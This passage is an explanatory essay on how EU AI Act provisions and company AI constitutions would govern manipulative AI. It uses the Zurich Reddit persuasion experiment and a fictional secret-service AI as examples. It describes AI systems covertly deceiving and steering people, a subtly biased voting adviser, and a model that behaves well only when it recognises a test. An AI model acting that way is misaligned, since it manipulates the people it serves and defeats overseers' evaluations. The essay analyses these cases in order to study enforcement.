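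This fits badly with the Commission's explanation of the ban, that manipulation can "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". When a chatbot secretly conditions a smoker to dislike cigarettes, she loses some control over her choices even if her lungs improve. The harms the Commission discusses are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a loss of control that leaves someone healthier and richer isn't obviously any of them. Tegmark's hidden protector god might therefore be legal as long as it made no serious mistakes.

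There are good reasons for requiring harm. Without that condition, the ban might cover a music service that plays something cheerful when it notices a listener is sad, or a company that tests its staff with fake fraudulent emails, and few people would want either fined millions of euros. But lawmakers could instead exempt such cases when people know in general terms what is going on. Employees can agree to occasional fake emails without knowing when to expect them, and the smoker could give the same kind of consent. The Commission applies this reasoning elsewhere in the guidelines, where it accepts subliminal language lessons for people who have freely agreed to them.

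Other European laws may protect the smoker where Article 5 does not. Doctors generally need a patient's consent, and data protection law limits what a chatbot may do with her medical details. But these laws apply to particular kinds of treatment and data, and none gives people a general right not to be manipulated by a machine for their own good.

The harm condition also favours interveners who are confident of success. Before the election on Chel, SC would have said that it could almost guarantee success, so significant harm was not reasonably likely. A regulator doesn't have to accept a company's own forecast, since the Commission wants an objective assessment of what the company could have foreseen. But the regulator would first have to find out about the intervention.

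The AI Act would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. The team's AI plainly deceived people, and the Act's ban on harmful deception by AI came into force while it was still posting, but nobody has shown that changing an opinion on the forum caused anyone significant harm. The Act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission warns that other testing in real-world conditions is not so readily exempt, and such tests normally require participants' informed consent.

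### The duty to disclose

Article 50 of the same law applies regardless of harm, and its duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless "this is obvious", as Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* puts it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark it in a form that computers can detect. Organizations that use AI to read people's emotions must tell those people they are doing so. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) must label it.

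Under the one extension still running, providers whose systems were already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to add the computer-readable marks, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). Nobody has to label material from before August.

AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human editor has properly reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it. The Zurich researchers did review their AI's comments, so a team that repeated the experiment today might claim this exception. The claim should fail, because the researchers posted under false names and nobody on the forum could have held them responsible. Such a team might do better to argue that a person who copies an AI's words into a forum is not running a chatbot.

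An AI label is worth having because people who know they are talking to a machine can ask who built it and what it is for. But the label may not weaken the machine's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI did not make them less persuasive.

### How the rules would apply to Azad

Suppose that SC were an AI developer in Europe, and that Gurgeh and the Azadians had the protection of all these rules.

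| Rule | What it would forbid | What it would allow | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Posing as an expelled drone and tempting Gurgeh to cheat | Saying nothing to the Azadians | Read the drone's records and test it in staged cases |
| Model Spec | Choosing the sights of the night walk for an undisclosed aim | The same walk with the aim explained | Compare what it shows to different people |
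| Article 5(1)(a) | Deceiving Gurgeh into a mission likely to get people killed | A similar deception that seemed likely to harm nobody | Work out what he would have done otherwise |
| Article 50 | Almost nothing | Hiding who sent the drone and why | See whether people know it is a machine |

Article 50 would have done little for Gurgeh, because he could see that he was dealing with drones. SC hid its purpose and its part in the blackmail, and the duty to disclose an AI does not cover the plans of the organization using it. A chatbot could announce that it was an AI at the start of every conversation and then spend an hour promoting whatever its owner wanted.

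The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security. SC is a secret service, so it would probably qualify for this exemption, and the law would then permit the whole operation. Without the exemption, Article 5 would seem to be the strongest protection, because it covers significant harm to other people, which includes a massacre. The company rules might bind a model that a company sold to SC, unless the two agreed on a specialized version with different rules.

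### How anyone would find out

The rule that chatbots must identify themselves is the easiest to enforce, but it would do the least against SC. An inspector can open a conversation with a chatbot and see whether it complies. Lies are harder to detect because the inspector must know the truth, but they at least appear in the record of a conversation.

A slight bias may not be visible in any single conversation. Suppose ten million undecided voters ask an AI adviser which of two parties suits them better. Honest advice would recommend each party to half of them, but the adviser secretly recommends one party to 52 per cent. The bias would affect 200,000 people, though each would receive a reasonable answer. A tester would need about 4,900 trial conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A university could run that many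 quite cheaply, but it would first need to know what honest advice looked like, and people would disagree about that on most political questions.

Anthropic has promised to report, in the documents it publishes about each model, where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. An online summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, says the company has released an evaluation of how well Claude follows the constitution. Such reporting is useful, but it has the same weakness as Contact's statistics, because the company that could be at fault also does the measuring. Anthropic's preference for judgement over fixed rules also makes outside checks harder, and its *Claude new constitution* acknowledges that strict rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test.

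A model might also behave well only when its input looks like a test. The Commission gives the example of a system that stops its unwanted behaviour when it recognizes an evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Testers can disguise their questions as ordinary ones, but a system capable enough to steer a society would probably be good at telling the difference. The alternative is to inspect real conversations, but many people have told a chatbot things they would not want an inspector to read.

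To enforce Article 5, a regulator must show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. That requires comparing them with similar people whom the AI did not influence, and there may be none if everybody uses the same AI. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the law can complain to the national authority, but people can complain only about influence they have noticed. On r/changemyview, whose members enjoy picking arguments apart, the AI posted for four months before the researchers revealed what they had done. Reddit's spam filter caught 21 of the 34 accounts in that time, and no other defence worked.

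A regulator would therefore need access to the company's records, including the private instructions it gives its models. An instruction to favour one party, or to withhold information from a useful person, would be much easier to find there than in what the AI said to the people it was steering.
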